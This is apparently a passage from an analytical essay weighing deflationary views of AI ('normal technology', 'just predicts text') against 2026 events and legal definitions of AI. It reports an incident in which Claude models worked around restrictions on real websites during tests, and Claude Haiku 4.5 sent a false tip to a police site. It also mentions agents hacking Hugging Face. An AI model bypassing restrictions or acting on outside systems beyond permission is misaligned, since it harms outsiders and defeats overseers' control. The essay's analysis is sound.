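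Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. A risk can be speculative in this sense and still deserve a lot of attention.

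The repaired argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse either, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). A hospital may take years to adopt a new tool, but someone attacking the hospital can use it at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They would spend money on defences, such as finding software flaws first and screening orders for synthetic DNA, because they think freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones and restrictions would delay attackers only briefly. So the leading advocates of "normal technology" disagree with their opponents at least as much about remedies as about whether there is any danger.

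Another way to repair the responsibility claim is to add that companies have a reason to prevent the harm their software does if the law makes them pay for it. This assumes that somebody enforces the law, which New York City mostly failed to do with its rules on hiring software.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved in November 2026 with help from AI. The proof helps to show which deflationary claims depend on what AI can do.

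The proof is compatible with the claim that the AI works by predicting text. If that claim is true, predicting text can contribute to some of the hardest mathematics, and the word "just" in "just predicts text" looks wrong. The proof is also evidence against describing the AI as a machine that haphazardly recombines what it has seen, because no training text contained a proof to copy.

The result's implications for the mind claim are less clear. A defender of the 2021 argument could say that mathematics is a special case. Whether a proof is correct depends only on its form, and a proof-checking program can verify each step without knowing what a prime number is, so a system that has only learned forms might be unusually good at proofs. This reply is fair, but it makes the mind claim even less useful as reassurance, because if a machine can do such work without understanding, a lack of understanding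 sets no obvious limit on what else it can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered this in their 2025 guide. They wrote that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. That is consistent, and a theorem about prime numbers doesn't change how a hospital works. But their prediction also means that such results can't test their view.

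Narayanan and Kapoor did make two testable predictions about capability. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit that chance imposes. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a contest on a wider range of questions in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie if both sides have reached the limit. If the bots keep improving at anything like that rate, the prediction will soon be wrong.

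Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction was that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't refute the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that people often give to charity voluntarily, but it leaves them with a fairly narrow claim to defend.

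Recursive self-improvement would matter more to Narayanan and Kapoor, who concede in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress points the other way, but the two findings are compatible because AI can speed up research a lot without being able to run it.

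### A false tip to the police

The other event concerns control. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune and The Business Times reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

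The incident doesn't show that Claude wanted to mislead anyone, so it doesn't refute the mind claim. The false tip is an example of what Bender and colleagues warned about, fluent text that enters a serious conversation although nobody meant it. The incident doesn't refute the mechanism claim either, since the tip was only text. It could reach the police because the system around the model had internet access.

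The evidence for the novelty claim is mixed. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But they say that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, and here a developer's own tests affected outsiders. The repaired argument's third premise also looks weaker. Anthropic could easily stop the software once it knew, but it took a long time to find out. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face are a more serious problem for that premise.

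Under Tucker's rules, a reporter would write that Anthropic ran tests in which its software could contact the public, and that the software's output included a false tip to the police. That wording is more useful than "Claude lied to the police" to anyone deciding who should be held responsible. An engineer trying to prevent another case also needs to know that nobody at Anthropic chose to send the tip, and that the software got past restrictions. That is hard to explain without describing what the software did.

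### The law does not ask about minds

Deflationary descriptions have even less force against legal definitions of the OECD type, which contain no test of understanding, belief or consciousness. The OECD and the European Commission explain "infers" and "objectives" in ways that do not require a mind. In American law, section 238(g) comes closer to such a test because it mentions systems "designed to think or act like a human", but a system can meet the section's definition without fitting that description.

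A system can therefore be "just a model" in every sense that Bender and colleagues intend and still be subject to the full set of duties. A logistic-regression credit scorer does not plausibly have a mind, but the EU's high-risk duties will probably apply to it. The EU and California also have rules for certain models themselves, so a company that says "it's only a model" may be describing something the law covers.

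Claims about mechanism can still matter in court if they are specific enough. The Commission's guidelines give a lender at least an argument if it tells a European regulator that its scorecard is an ordinary logistic regression, but it has no argument if it says only that the scorecard doesn't really understand borrowers.
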